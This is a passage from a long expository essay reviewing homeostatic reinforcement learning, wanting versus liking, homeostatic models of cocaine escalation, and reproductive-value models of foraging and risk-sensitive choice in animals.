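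Rats learn to do something similar when ethanol cools them. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received an ethanol injection every day after a distinctive cue, and the experimenters measured their temperature four times over the next two hours. The rats' temperature fell well below normal on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. After several days of the cue without ethanol, this response weakened, and the next dose had a stronger cooling effect again.

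Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could respond to the cue either by warming up or by doing nothing. An hour later, the simulated ethanol lowered their temperature whatever they had chosen. The agents gradually learned to warm up, and they overshot their normal temperature when the ethanol was withheld. Keramati and Gutkin fitted the model's parameters to the first eight days and used them to predict the rest. The simulation shows that this kind of reward is enough to teach an agent to act in advance. It is weaker evidence of how rats learn to do so, because the modellers gave the agents a ready-made warming response and only two options.

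A better test would use an action with no built-in connection to temperature. On Keramati and Gutkin's reading, theories of allostasis treat anticipatory responses as reflexes. Homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming.

The reviewer's example of 45 °C raises another problem, because an animal cannot learn that a fatal temperature is bad by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation of 100,000 agents, each with one internal variable that started 30 units from its setpoint. At every step an agent could move the variable up or down by one unit, starting with no information about which direction was better. On average, the agents settled at the setpoint, and over 1,500 steps none was ever more than 61 units away from it.

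An untrained agent chooses at random, and long random runs in one direction are rare. The probability of three upward steps in a row is one in eight, and the probability of ten is about one in a thousand. The agent therefore soon turns back, and when it returns to a state where a step away from the setpoint has already brought it a negative reward, it is less likely to take that step again. This learning clearly helped. Among 100,000 agents that moved purely at random for 1,500 steps, those that strayed farthest would have ended well over 150 units from where they started.

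Still, the simulated agents could not die. The figure of 61 was a result of the simulation, and if the lethal limit had been 50, some of them would have crossed it. They also moved in small steps in an environment that never disturbed them, whereas a real animal can fall through the ice. The simulation also does not support the argument about discounting, because the agents stayed within bounds even when Keramati and Gutkin switched discounting off.

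### Estimating the benefit from the taste

That leaves the food in the vein. Keramati and Gutkin explain it in the same way as the water delivered to the stomach: animals learn from what they sense, not from what they absorb. In the formula, the taste of a food gives an estimate, $\hat{K}$, of what it will do for the body, and the animal's reward depends on this estimate:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + \hat{K}).$$

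The internal state changes by the true amount, $K$. Food infused into a vein has no taste, so $\hat{K}$ is zero and the animal gets no reward, even though its need goes down. Saccharin is the opposite case, because it tastes nourishing but supplies no energy. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body near its setpoints now holds only if the estimates are right on average. An animal that overestimates a food's effect may eat too much of it.

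The estimate must come from either evolution or experience. Duriez and colleagues let simulated rats correct it slightly after every drink, and gave them a single estimate for sodium and lithium, which taste alike to rats. They set the model's parameters so that sodium-depleted simulated rats, offered sodium and potassium solutions, would take about a tenth of their drink from the potassium, as real rats do. The same simulated rats then drank roughly equal amounts of lithium and sodium, which also matches real rats.

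The agents' prediction errors, the difference between the reward they got and the reward they expected, shrank between the first five infusions of salt and the last five. Dopamine release in five real rats shrank by a similar amount. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because Duriez and colleagues scaled both sets of numbers to agree on the first five infusions, leaving only the size of the decline to compare. Also, with five rats, even a fairly large discrepancy might not reach statistical significance.

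The simulations produced two effects that experimenters could look for in rats. When agents could choose between sodium and lithium, their estimate of what a salty drink does for the body settled at about half the true value of sodium, because about half of the salty drinks contained no sodium. Agents given only lithium drank it at first and then stopped.

*Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) used the same idea to explain an experiment with mice that were short of sodium. Salt water in the stomach before a test did not noticeably reduce how much salt water the mice drank, but a constant salty taste in the mouth during the test did. In the simulation, the constant taste made even doing nothing seem to supply sodium, so the simulated agents were rewarded for it and drank less.

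The theory has more trouble explaining why rats approached the salt lever as soon as they were short of sodium, before they had tasted salt in that state. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could not do this, because they store a value for each action and need new experience to change it. Keramati and Gutkin had already suggested a solution in 2011. An agent that remembers what each lever delivers, rather than how good the lever used to be, can apply the formula to that outcome and its current bodily state to calculate the new value immediately. The theory can therefore explain the rats' behavior, but only if they remembered what the lever delivered.

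For habits, which do seem to rely on stored values, Keramati and Gutkin propose a cruder adjustment. When an animal's overall drive rises, all its stored values rise in proportion. A rat that becomes hungrier would then press a lever harder out of habit for water as well as for food. Hull similarly proposed a general drive that energizes all behavior. If Keramati and Gutkin's proposal is right, the brain uses a single number for the whole body's need, in addition to the separate signals of hunger and thirst.

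### Adding degrees to millimoles

The formula adds a deviation in temperature, in degrees, to a deviation in sodium, in millimoles per litre, so the result depends on the units. In the example above, the animal with a food deficit of 8 and a water deficit of 6 got a reward of 22.5 from two units of food and 7.5 from two units of water. If we measure water in units half the size, the same animal has a water deficit of 12, and the same drink cuts it to 8. The food is now worth about 9 and the water about 67, so the animal should drink instead of eating.

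To avoid this, one has to weight the variables by deciding, for example, how many degrees of cold are as bad as a millimole of missing sodium. The formula does not supply these weights. Uchida and colleagues, who extended the model to water and sodium together, assumed that the two contribute equally. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, and that the body seems to prioritize the concentration of its fluids over the amount of water or sodium. They also took the values of $m$ and $n$ from the 2014 paper without investigating them further.

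Most simulations have avoided this difficulty by modelling only one need. The ethanol simulation modelled only temperature, the key-pecking simulation only water, and Duriez and colleagues' simulation only sodium. With one variable, changing its weight only scales all the rewards, and the modeller can adjust for that elsewhere. So the theory's successes mostly support the idea that reward depends on reducing *a* need. They give much less support to the claim that one distance covers all needs, which is the claim that matters for a single scale of value.

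Researchers could estimate the weights from an animal's choices. If a rat with known deficits of food and water is indifferent between a pellet and a drink, that fixes the rate between them. But Keramati and Gutkin begin their case for the theory by objecting that psychologists define reward circularly, saying that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. They wanted to define reward by physiology instead. Estimating the weights from choices would again make the measure partly a summary of behaviour, though it could still be tested, because weights from one experiment have to predict choices in the next.

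The formula also treats deviations of a variable in either direction alike, so a body temperature of 42 °C produces the same drive as one of 32 °C. Yet Cannon's figures show that heat becomes dangerous much closer to normal than cold does. Separate weights for hot and cold could fix this, but they would add more free parameters. A reviewer who identified himself as the originator of the free energy principle, a rival theory, argued that the parameters already in the model undermined its claim to show what an animal *ought* to do. Another reviewer wanted the model to fit its parameters to one set of data and then reproduce other data without refitting. Keramati and Gutkin answered that their data came from different species, which may need different values, and that the main patterns hold over a wide range of values. That is a fair defence of patterns such as learning to warm up before a dose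 of ethanol, but it does not cover an animal's choice between food and water, which flips when the weights change.

### Where the setpoints come from

The theory also takes the setpoints as given. Some people think that a variable merely settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two accounts differ only in description. If a system settles at some point, one can write down an energy function that is lowest there, use it as the drive, and call the lowest point the setpoint.

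Knowing where a variable settles is enough to locate its setpoint but not to determine the size of the rewards, because many drive functions are lowest at the same point. If drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint, cutting a deficit from 8 to 6 gives a little over twice the reward of cutting it from 4 to 2. If drive is the fourth power of the deviation, it gives almost twelve times the reward.

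Moving setpoints create another ambiguity. A fever can be described as a rise in the temperature setpoint, which would make the warmth rewarding in itself. Yoshida and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the setpoint stays the same and the body accepts a temporary error in temperature because heat helps clear the infection, which reduces the total error in the long run. A temperature chart would look the same under both descriptions, but under the second the warmth is valuable for its later benefit rather than in itself.

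Keramati and Gutkin limited the theory to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system and left social company and novelty as a challenge for later. Yoshida and colleagues go further. They take up Juechems and Summerfield's suggestion that people's financial goals act as setpoints, and they cite recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track an animal's social state and signal it to dopamine neurons, much as other circuits signal hunger. The social evidence is more promising because researchers can measure a brain circuit separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A financial goal can rise as soon as someone reaches it, which lets the theory fit almost anything that person does.

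### Surprise and survival

The free energy principle does without a separate reward. In this account, organisms act to keep their surprise low. Surprise is a technical term here for how improbable it is that an organism of a given kind would be in a given state. A fish out of water, for example, is in a surprising state. If $p(H)$ is the probability of finding the organism in internal state $H$, its surprise is $-\ln p(H)$. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) set out to connect this approach with theories of how animals learn associations.

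Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive and surprise are equivalent. If $p(H)$ is proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$, surprise equals drive plus a constant, which cancels when we subtract one state's surprise from another's. A reward of 1 then means that the animal has moved to a state about 2.7 times as probable as the one it left. They think the two theories differ mainly in mechanism. In their theory an animal must compute a reward and learn from it, while in the free energy theory it infers the causes of its sensations and acts to make those sensations match what it expects. The reviewer from the free energy side thought that a model based on that theory could explain the same experiments.

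Rarity is not a reliable measure of how bad a state is for an animal, so we cannot get the missing exchange rates by equating drive with surprise, which would make a deviation in temperature and one in sodium equally bad if they were equally rare. A rare state need not be bad, and a common one, such as hunger in many wild animals, need not be good. Keramati and Gutkin themselves remarked in 2011 that animals are usually below their setpoints, which does not fit a probability distribution that peaks at the setpoint and falls off equally on both sides.

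Survival looks like a better basis for the weights. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, suggest that constraints based on survival could avoid some of the theory's problems, and they have argued that the properties of the drive function are compatible with curves relating an animal's internal state to its chance of surviving. With such curves, one could compare a change of one degree with a change of one millimole by how much each adds to the risk of death. Overheating would automatically count for more than cooling if it were more likely to kill.

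Survival can still be turned into reward in more than one way. Suppose that food raises an animal's chance of surviving its hunger from 80 to 90 per cent. If the animal is not thirsty, its overall chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points. If thirst alone would kill it half the time, and the two risks are independent, its overall chance rises by only 5 points, from 40 to 45 per cent. If reward is the rise in the chance of survival, thirst makes food less valuable, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. But if the drive is minus the logarithm of the chance of survival, the form that matches surprise, the food is worth the same in both cases and the competition between needs disappears. The curves also depend on where the animal lives, since a lack of water that hardly matters beside a river can be fatal in a desert.

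## When reward and bodily benefit come apart

A dehydrated mouse at a water spout works for the water, seems to enjoy it, becomes less dehydrated and is better off for drinking. Homeostatic reinforcement learning relies on these four things occurring together, because it uses the fall in drive to explain both what an animal pursues and how it regulates its body. Researchers judge pursuit by how hard an animal works or how much it eats, enjoyment by its facial reactions (or by ratings, in people), a deficit by physiological tests, and benefit by following the animal's health, which can take months. But any of the four can change without the others. A mouse that drinks before sleep, for example, benefits without having a deficit to reduce.

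### Wanting and liking

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward and its cues, from "liking", the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. He puts both terms in quotation marks to signal that either process can occur without a conscious feeling.

The distinction grew out of unexpected findings about dopamine, which most researchers in the 1980s thought was the source of pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they showed the usual pleasure reactions when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, and they could still learn to find the taste disgusting. People with Parkinson's disease,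 who are short of dopamine, also give normal pleasure ratings to milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about such things in daily life.

*Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* (1991) describes the opposite case, in which rats ate more without liking food more. The experimenters cooled or heated the hypothalamus with an implanted probe called a thermode. Cooling made rats eat, but heating did not. Neither changed the rats' facial reactions to tastes, even in the rats that ate during cooling. The same kind of measure detected the effect of a full stomach in the experiment on hunger that Berridge published that year, so it is less likely that the measure was too coarse to show a change here. The cooled rats may have eaten because their brains registered cold, and a cold animal needs extra fuel, but the experiment did not test this.

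Liking does not follow need exactly either. In Berridge's hunger experiment, rats reacted with more pleasure to plain water after a day or two without food than after a filling meal, even though water supplies no energy and they had been able to drink throughout.

Rolls gives less weight to such separations between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) sets out his theory that genes specify certain things as goals, and that the same specification makes an animal work for a goal and feel something on getting it. This would be a simple arrangement, and many of the clearest separations do come from experiments with a probe, a lesion or an electrode. Those experiments prove that wanting and liking have partly different mechanisms, but they are little guide to how often the two diverge in a healthy animal.

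Reward and bodily benefit can diverge in people even without surgery. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons delivered a placebo, and the dose had no detectable effect on their hearts or blood vessels. They still pressed the cocaine button more often.

Berridge also argues that relief from need is a poor explanation of wanting. Rats will work to switch on an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, and free stimulation through the same electrode can make them start eating, drinking or mating. If hunger were unpleasant and reward were relief from it, an electrode that makes a rat want to eat should be punishing. In his view, need mostly acts by making the things that meet it more attractive. Rats do not eat more in a place where they have been hungry without food, but a cue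 for food they ate while hungry can make them eat again even when they are full.

He also cites dogs that received their daily calories through a vein but kept eating their usual amounts and became obese. This is awkward for Keramati and Gutkin's theory as well as Hull's. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, infused food still reduces the deficit, so it should make eating less rewarding. One could reply that the dogs were regulating something the infusion did not affect, such as how full their stomachs were, but then their need for energy did not govern their eating.

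### Sweetness without energy

Suppose the animal that lacks 8 units of food sips saccharin, which tastes like 2 units of food but supplies no energy. The formula gives the sip a reward of 28, the same as for 2 units of real food. But the deficit is still 8, so the next sip is worth 28 again, and the animal could go on collecting reward while it starved.

How long the mistake lasts depends on where the estimate comes from. Saccharin should gradually lose its appeal if the animal learns the estimate from what happens after meals, but the appeal could last for life if evolution fixed the estimate. Berridge describes an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for nutrients delivered straight to the stomach together with a mouthful of saccharin, but not for the nutrients alone or a sweet taste alone. A mistaken estimate explains why the rats did not press for the tasteless nutrients. It does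 not explain why they did not press for sweetness alone, unless they had already learned that it brought no bodily benefit.

### Food that stays attractive to a full animal

Food loaded with fat, sugar or salt does nourish, so the trouble with it is different. Keramati and Gutkin represent its extra attraction by adding a term to the reward:

$$r = D(H) - D(H+K) + T.$$

$T$ is zero for ordinary food and positive for very palatable food, and it does not depend on how hungry the animal is. The simulated agents started 50 units below the setpoint. Agents given ordinary food rose to the setpoint and stayed there. Agents given palatable food of equal nutritional content ate more in total and settled above the setpoint. Agents that could choose between the two foods preferred the palatable one and also settled above the setpoint.

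They stop eventually because each bite past the setpoint raises drive by more than the bite before. Suppose that drive is the square of the error, a bite is one unit and $T$ is 10. The fifth bite past the setpoint raises drive by 9, from 16 to 25. This is less than $T$, so the bite is still worth taking. The sixth would raise drive by 11, which is more than $T$. An agent that weighs one bite at a time therefore stops 5 units above the setpoint.

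But an agent with no $T$ and a setpoint 5 units higher would put the same value on each of those bites. Someone who watched an animal eat only the palatable food could not tell whether it was overshooting its setpoint or defending a new one. Offering plain food would distinguish the two cases, because at 3 units above the old setpoint, only the animal with the raised setpoint would still eat it.

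Keramati and Gutkin had some physiological grounds for the extra term $T$. Very palatable food triggers a strong release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and drugs that stimulate opioid receptors there make animals eat more, especially fatty food. Still, they chose the form of $T$ themselves, and a bonus that ignores need will produce overeating if it is large enough. The simulation shows what such a bonus would do, but not whether real overeaters have one.

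### Cocaine and the rising setpoint

In the theory's account of drugs, the setpoint changes. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, assume that cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, which then falls as the body clears the drug. They suspect that the variable reflects dopamine's effect on neurons in the nucleus accumbens. When the variable is below its setpoint, an infusion is rewarding because it brings the variable closer to that setpoint. Each infusion also raises the setpoint slightly, and the setpoint falls back only slowly during abstinence. A raised setpoint would also explain tolerance. *The traps of adaptation* points out that a small dose no longer produces the euphoria it once did.

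The model is mainly meant to explain a 1998 experiment. Rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day took a low, steady amount. Rats with six hours a day took more and more, until their intake was 200 per cent higher than that of the one-hour group. In the model, 23 hours without the drug undo the effect of a one-hour session on the setpoint, but 18 hours do not undo the effect of a six-hour session, so the setpoint climbs from day to day. Maintaining a higher level also takes more cocaine, because the body clears the drug faster when there is more of it.

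Keramati and colleagues tested a less obvious prediction on 21 rats. After an hour at 1 milligram per infusion, the dose dropped without warning to an eighth of that. Earlier regulatory models assumed that a rat takes more as soon as its drug level falls to the setpoint, so they predicted a simple switch to a faster steady rate. In the new model, a rat lets the level fall below the setpoint because it expects a large dose to carry it back above, so when the dose turns out to be small, it has to catch up with a burst of responses. The rats did respond in a burst, and the first two intervals between infusions after the change were significantly shorter than the later ones. Data from 17 other rats confirmed another prediction, that animals willing to work for the smallest doses would also reach the highest rates of infusion.

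The model's weak point is its assumption that a rat has a deficit before it ever tries cocaine. Without one, the drug would have no value to the rat. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so most would need to have this deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages cause it, and cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats in a large, varied colony drank much less morphine than rats caged alone. But they acknowledge that the deficit can currently be measured only by the drug-taking it is supposed to explain.

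Addiction researchers have also proposed models that don't require a deficit. David Redish's 2004 paper *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* starts from a learning signal that normally fades once an animal fully expects a reward. In this model, cocaine adds a burst of dopamine that expectation can't cancel, so the animal keeps raising its estimate of the drug's value. Robinson and Berridge think that drugs make the wanting system more reactive, especially to cues, while liking stays the same or declines.

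Recent experiments give some support to each view. In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) gave 37 rats fixed infusions of cocaine at several points over eight weeks. On the drug, 22 of them came to run around less than at first and 14 more, but the two groups gave themselves similar amounts. How active a rat was in the minutes before the lever appeared, and how often it visited the lever's location during that time, better predicted its intake. This counts against tolerance as the cause of escalation, though running around may be a poor measure of the variable in the homeostatic model.

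The effect of breaks between doses is a more direct problem for the homeostatic model. Robinson and Berridge report that rats develop more addiction-like behaviour when they take cocaine in short binges with breaks than when they have it for six hours without a break. The model seems to imply the opposite, since breaks give the setpoint time to fall.

Burgeno, Farero and colleagues (2023), in *Cocaine Seeking And Taking Are Oppositely Regulated By Dopamine*, found evidence for both regulation and wanting in the same animals. Only 27 of their 66 rats with six-hour access to cocaine increased their intake. In those rats, the light and tone that accompanied each infusion triggered less and less dopamine release when the rat produced them by taking the drug, but more and more when they came unexpectedly. Using light to stimulate dopamine release as the rats took cocaine made those with escalating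 intake take less, as expected if they were regulating a level. Stimulating it when the signals came unexpectedly made rats approach them more eagerly. Rats also worked harder for the signals after a month without cocaine than after one day, although the homeostatic model implies that their need should have been falling throughout. The model therefore seems to explain how much cocaine a rat takes in a session better than why it seeks more.

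### Mistaken estimates and missing terms

One can treat these failures as errors in reward, understood as the brain's estimate of what the body needs. Saccharin, rich food and drugs would then exploit weaknesses in that estimate, much as an optical illusion exploits weaknesses in vision, and need would remain the standard for judging reward. Alternatively, reward may never have been only about need. Animals may want and like some things for their own sake, in which case $T$ merely restores what the theory left out.

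The formula suggests a way to decide between them. Overestimating a food's effect makes a hungry animal too eager, but it cannot make a full one keep eating. If the animal is already at its setpoint and judges from taste that a bite will supply 2 units, it expects to overshoot, and the reward is −4. A term like $T$ stays positive even when the animal is full. So if animals with no deficit lose interest in sweet food once signals of fullness have had time to reach the brain, that favours the mistaken estimate, and if they keep working for it, that favours an additional source of reward.

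Another test is to feed rats for weeks on two foods that nourish them equally well, one of which tastes much better. If their preference for the tastier food comes from a learned estimate of nutrition, it should fade with experience. A lasting preference would fit either the missing term or an estimate fixed by evolution, and only the test on full animals could then distinguish the two.

The limited evidence suggests that reward depends on something besides need. Berridge's rats did not find sugar disgusting even on a full stomach, and Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which stimulating the brain's reward circuits kept animals eating long after they had enough energy. But the stimulation was artificial, and the rats may have had full stomachs without having reached their setpoints.

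The decisive test of the homeostatic model for cocaine would be whether a rat with no prior deficit finds the drug rewarding. This requires a way to measure the deficit without watching the rat take drugs. Rat Park does not settle the question, because the colony rats may have had a smaller deficit or just more appealing things to do. Even if the model passed this test, it would raise a problem for anyone who judges what is good for an animal by what it needs. Once the setpoint has risen, an infusion does reduce the rat's drive, so the rat has estimated its need correctly, but the drug is still bad for it. To call this need false, we would have to explain why the old setpoint was right and the new one is wrong, and the formula for drive does not distinguish between them.

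## Fitness and energy as common measures of different needs

Homeostatic reinforcement learning measures value relative to a setpoint, so it can't be used to judge whether the setpoint itself is good. Evolutionary biologists can make that judgment, because they evaluate a body temperature, a store of fat or a craving by its effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued for using this effect as a common currency for comparing an animal's options. For example, a vole that leaves cover to eat a seed gains energy but risks being caught by a hawk. Energy and the risk of death are measured in different units, but they can be compared by how much each changes the number of offspring the vole can expect to have.

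### Reproductive value

In *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins define an animal's reproductive value, in the simplest case, as the number of surviving offspring it can expect from now on, given its present state and the time. The state can include its energy reserves, temperature, health and territory size. A dead animal has a reproductive value of zero.

Suppose an animal in state $x$ at time $t$ takes action $u$. The number of offspring it can then expect is

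$$H(x,t;u) = B(x,t;u) + E_u\big[V(X_{t+1},\,t+1)\big].$$

$B$ is the number of surviving offspring it produces in this period, and the second term is the average reproductive value of the states it may be in next, including death. The animal's reproductive value now, $V(x,t)$, is the value of $H$ for the best action. When no breeding is possible, $B$ is zero and the recursion becomes

$$V(x,t) = \max_u\,(1-z_u)\,E_u\big[V(X_{t+1},\,t+1)\big],$$

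where $z_u$ is the chance that action $u$ gets the animal killed, and the average now covers only the states it may reach alive. The value of a state now depends on the values of later states, so one starts at a time when the values are known and works backwards.

Take a bird that needs 3 units of reserve at dusk to survive the night. In each period it can forage safely and gain 1 unit, or forage in the open and gain 2 units with a 10 per cent chance of death. Ignore the energy it burns during the day, and give survival until morning a value of 1. Working back from dusk gives these values, with the best action in brackets:

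| Reserves | At dusk | One period left | Two periods left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (neither helps) | 0.9 (either) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 (risky) | 1 (safe) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 (safe) | 1 (safe) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (safe) | 1 (safe) |

With 1 unit and one period left, safe foraging brings the bird to only 2 units, and it dies in the night. The risky option brings the bird to 3 units if it survives, so that option is worth 0.9 and the bird should take it. With 1 unit and two periods left, the bird can reach 3 units safely, which is worth 1, while the risky option is still worth 0.9. The bird is 2 units short in both cases, so its drive would be the same, but the best action is different.

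The value of food also changes as dusk approaches. With one period left, a free unit of food is worth 0.9 to a bird with no reserves and 0.1 to a bird with 1 unit. At dusk, the same unit is worth nothing to either bird, because both will die anyway, but it saves a bird with 2 units. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, by contrast, the neediest animal always gains the most from a meal.

The recursion also shows why an animal might discount the future. Later offspring count for less because the animal may not live to have them, so the chance of survival acts as the discount factor. A reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's theory suggested much the same explanation. In the recursion, though, the discount depends on what the animal does, since foraging in the open reduces the value of its entire future by a tenth.

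Mating enters the same sum. As Houston and McNamara (1988), in *A framework for the functional analysis of behaviour*, explain, an action can add to reproductive success directly, or indirectly by changing the animal's state, as eating does. Suppose an animal can expect 2 more offspring if it stays hidden, and a mating would add 0.3 offspring but carry a 10 per cent risk of death. The mating gives a total of $0.3 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.1$, so it is worth the risk. A younger animal with 4 offspring still to come should stay hidden, because it would get only 3.9 by mating. (Whether the older animal is itself better off for taking the risk is a separate question.)

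### How much danger a meal is worth

For the vole, let $e$ be the energy in the food, $z$ the chance that a predator kills it in the open, and 1 the energy it burns in a period. It should leave cover if

$$V(x+e-1) - V(x-1) \;>\; z\,V(x+e-1),$$

with all values taken one period later. The left side is what the food adds to its expected offspring, and the right side is the chance of death times what it would lose by dying. In many situations each extra unit of reserves adds less value than the one before. A well-fed vole then has less to gain from the food and more to lose by dying, so there is a level of reserves above which it should stay hidden. The greater the danger, the lower that level is.

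When an animal can vary its foraging continuously, McNamara and Houston's rule is to maximize

$$\gamma\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} - M V,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the rate at which it gains energy, not a discount factor, and $M$ is the rate at which foragers like it get killed. Dividing by $V$ gives $\theta\gamma - M$, with $\theta = \frac{1}{V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}$. (The paper prints this as $\gamma - \theta V$, apparently by mistake.) The quantity $\theta$ is an exchange rate between energy and danger. If an extra gram of fat raises an animal's reproductive value by 2 per cent, the animal should accept an extra risk of death of up to about 2 per cent to get it.

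*An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting* uses the same idea to measure how strong an animal's urge to eat should be. The measure is the highest risk of death the animal should accept to gain a fixed amount of reserves. With one period left, our bird should accept almost any risk for an extra unit of food if it has none, a risk of up to 10 per cent if it has 1 unit, and no risk if it has 2.

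One could also calculate such a rate for water, sodium or body temperature, and use these rates as the weights that the formula for drive does not specify. This would require knowing how each variable affects survival and breeding in the animal's habitat.

### Fat, cold and hawks in winter

McNamara and Houston applied their method to small birds in northern winters. Fat helps these birds survive long nights and storms, but they carry much less than they could. McNamara showed that if danger did not depend on a bird's weight, the strategy with the best long-term survival would leave birds spread over every level of fat up to the maximum. He and Houston therefore looked for ways that fat makes predation more likely, and identified two. A heavy bird burns more energy in flight, so it must spend more time foraging in view of predators, and it is worse at escaping them.

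In these models, a bird does best when one more gram of fat would raise its risk of predation as much as it lowers its risk of starvation. At that point, far more birds die from predation than from starvation. More food can even cause more starvation. If a poor but safe feeding place improves slightly, birds should spend more time there and less at a rich but dangerous one. Fewer then die from predation, but they also eat less on average, so more starve. The number of deaths from hunger, thirst or cold would therefore be a poor guide to how much weight each need should get.

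Brodin, Nilsson and Nord (2017), in *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, added body temperature to this kind of model. Small birds such as tits have a body temperature of about 42 °C during the day, but on cold nights they may let it fall to 35 °C to save energy. Every five minutes for 100 winter days, a simulated bird could forage hard, forage cautiously, rest, or lower, raise or hold its temperature. Cooling by the maximum of 7 °C cut its resting energy use by 30 per cent but made it easier prey. The model had no separate penalty for being cold. A bird scored 1 if it survived the winter and 0 if it died.

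Cooling at night raised the chance of surviving the winter from 0.13 to 0.71. The best strategy was to start cooling at dusk and start warming up about half an hour before dawn. When food was 20 to 30 per cent more plentiful, birds did better to stay warm all night, even though they still had to forage all day. Real blue tits also stop cooling at night when they have unlimited food. So whether it is good for a bird to be seven degrees below its normal temperature can depend on how much food is available.

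The model puts degrees of body temperature and grams of fat on one scale without a setpoint for either. But the relative value of a degree and a gram comes from Brodin and colleagues' estimates of how dangerous it is to be cold, fat or out in the open. They also left out some harms, such as the weaker immune response that cold birds seem to have.

In *Foraging currencies, metabolism and behavioural routines*, Houston and McNamara (2013) modelled foraging in which hard work can damage a bird's condition. They found that no simple currency, such as energy gained per unit of time or per unit of energy spent, describes the best behaviour in this case, although reproductive value still does. Biologists had often assumed that foragers maximize a simple currency. A bird may even do best to work less hard than it would if it were maximizing efficiency, the energy gained per unit of energy spent.

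### Do hungry animals gamble?

The best-known test of these ideas concerns risk-sensitive foraging, in which an animal chooses between food sources with the same average yield but different variability. Suppose our bird, with no predators around, can have 1 unit for certain or a coin flip between 2 units and nothing. With one period left and 2 units in reserve, it should take the certain unit, which is all it needs. With 1 unit in reserve, it should gamble, because the certain unit would leave it short. More generally, under the energy budget rule, a forager should avoid variability if it expects to have enough energy by dusk and prefer it if it does not.

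The formula for drive instead predicts that the bird with 1 unit in reserve should take the certain unit, even though it would then die that night, with a smaller deficit. With the exponents 4 and 2, the bird's drive starts at 4. The certain unit reduces it to 1, and the gamble reduces it to 2 on average.

Early experiments with small birds called juncos supported the energy budget rule, and so does a recent one with lizards. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, taught 46 wild-caught lizards that one colour of dish always held two mealworms and another held either four or none. Lizards that could feed every day chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. Lizards that went without food for 48 hours between test days chose the constant dish 7.5 times on average and the variable dish 10 times.

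The difference is in the direction the rule predicts, but each group still chose its less favoured dish more than 40 per cent of the time, whereas under the rule it should have made the same choice every time. It is also unclear whether the hungry lizards were in danger of starving, because Banerjee and Thaker did not measure their energy budgets, and average changes in body weight did not differ significantly between the groups. Two days without food may have made the lizards hungry without putting them below any threshold for survival.

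Most experiments have not found the predicted switch. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. They also point out that an animal that gambles because it is short of food should gamble again after a loss, since it is then even shorter. Monkeys and people often do the opposite, repeating a choice that succeeded and abandoning one that failed. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in those with fixed rewards when travel between patches was quick. When travel took longer, which made food harder to come by, they spent equal time in both, so scarcity made them less cautious but did not make them seek out risk.

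Defenders of reproductive value can reply that the energy budget rule is only one of its consequences and holds only in special conditions. Suppose a bird needs 3 units of energy to survive and 5 to breed as well. Survival alone is worth 5 in reproductive value, and survival with breeding is worth 7. The bird can have 4 units for certain, an even chance of 3 or 5, or an even chance of 1 or 7. These options are worth 5, 6 and 3.5 on average, so the bird should choose the moderate gamble. In one experiment, rufous hummingbirds did prefer an intermediate level of variability. Laboratory animals also cannot know that the odds will stay the same and that no storm or predator will come, so a choice that looks wrong in the laboratory may follow from a rule that works well in the wild.

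This defence is reasonable, but it can go too far. If biologists may add a threshold or an imagined predator whenever an animal makes a choice the theory didn't predict, they can fit reproductive value to any behaviour. To avoid this, they have to estimate the values from the animal's ecology before testing the predictions. The evidence is strong against the energy budget rule as a general description of animal behaviour, but much weaker against the wider theory, which better predicted the behaviour of blue tits with plenty of food.

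Theories about how animals judge amounts do not explain the results much better. One proposes that animals remember large rewards less precisely than small ones. It predicts that an animal will always choose a certain amount over a gamble between two equally likely amounts with the same average. But Houston and Rosenström list cases in which pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes and people preferred the gamble.

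### Energy saved as the brain's currency

In *A metabolic framework for reward*, Cohen and Atzil (2026) propose energy use as a common currency, which would be easier to measure than an animal's reproductive value. Shivering, breathing faster and fighting an infection all use energy, and Cohen and Atzil think the brain's basic aim is to manage this use efficiently. They estimate how much energy a response uses from its size and duration. On their account, rising energy use motivates the animal to act, and falling energy use, which can be felt as pleasure, reinforces whatever the animal did to reduce it.

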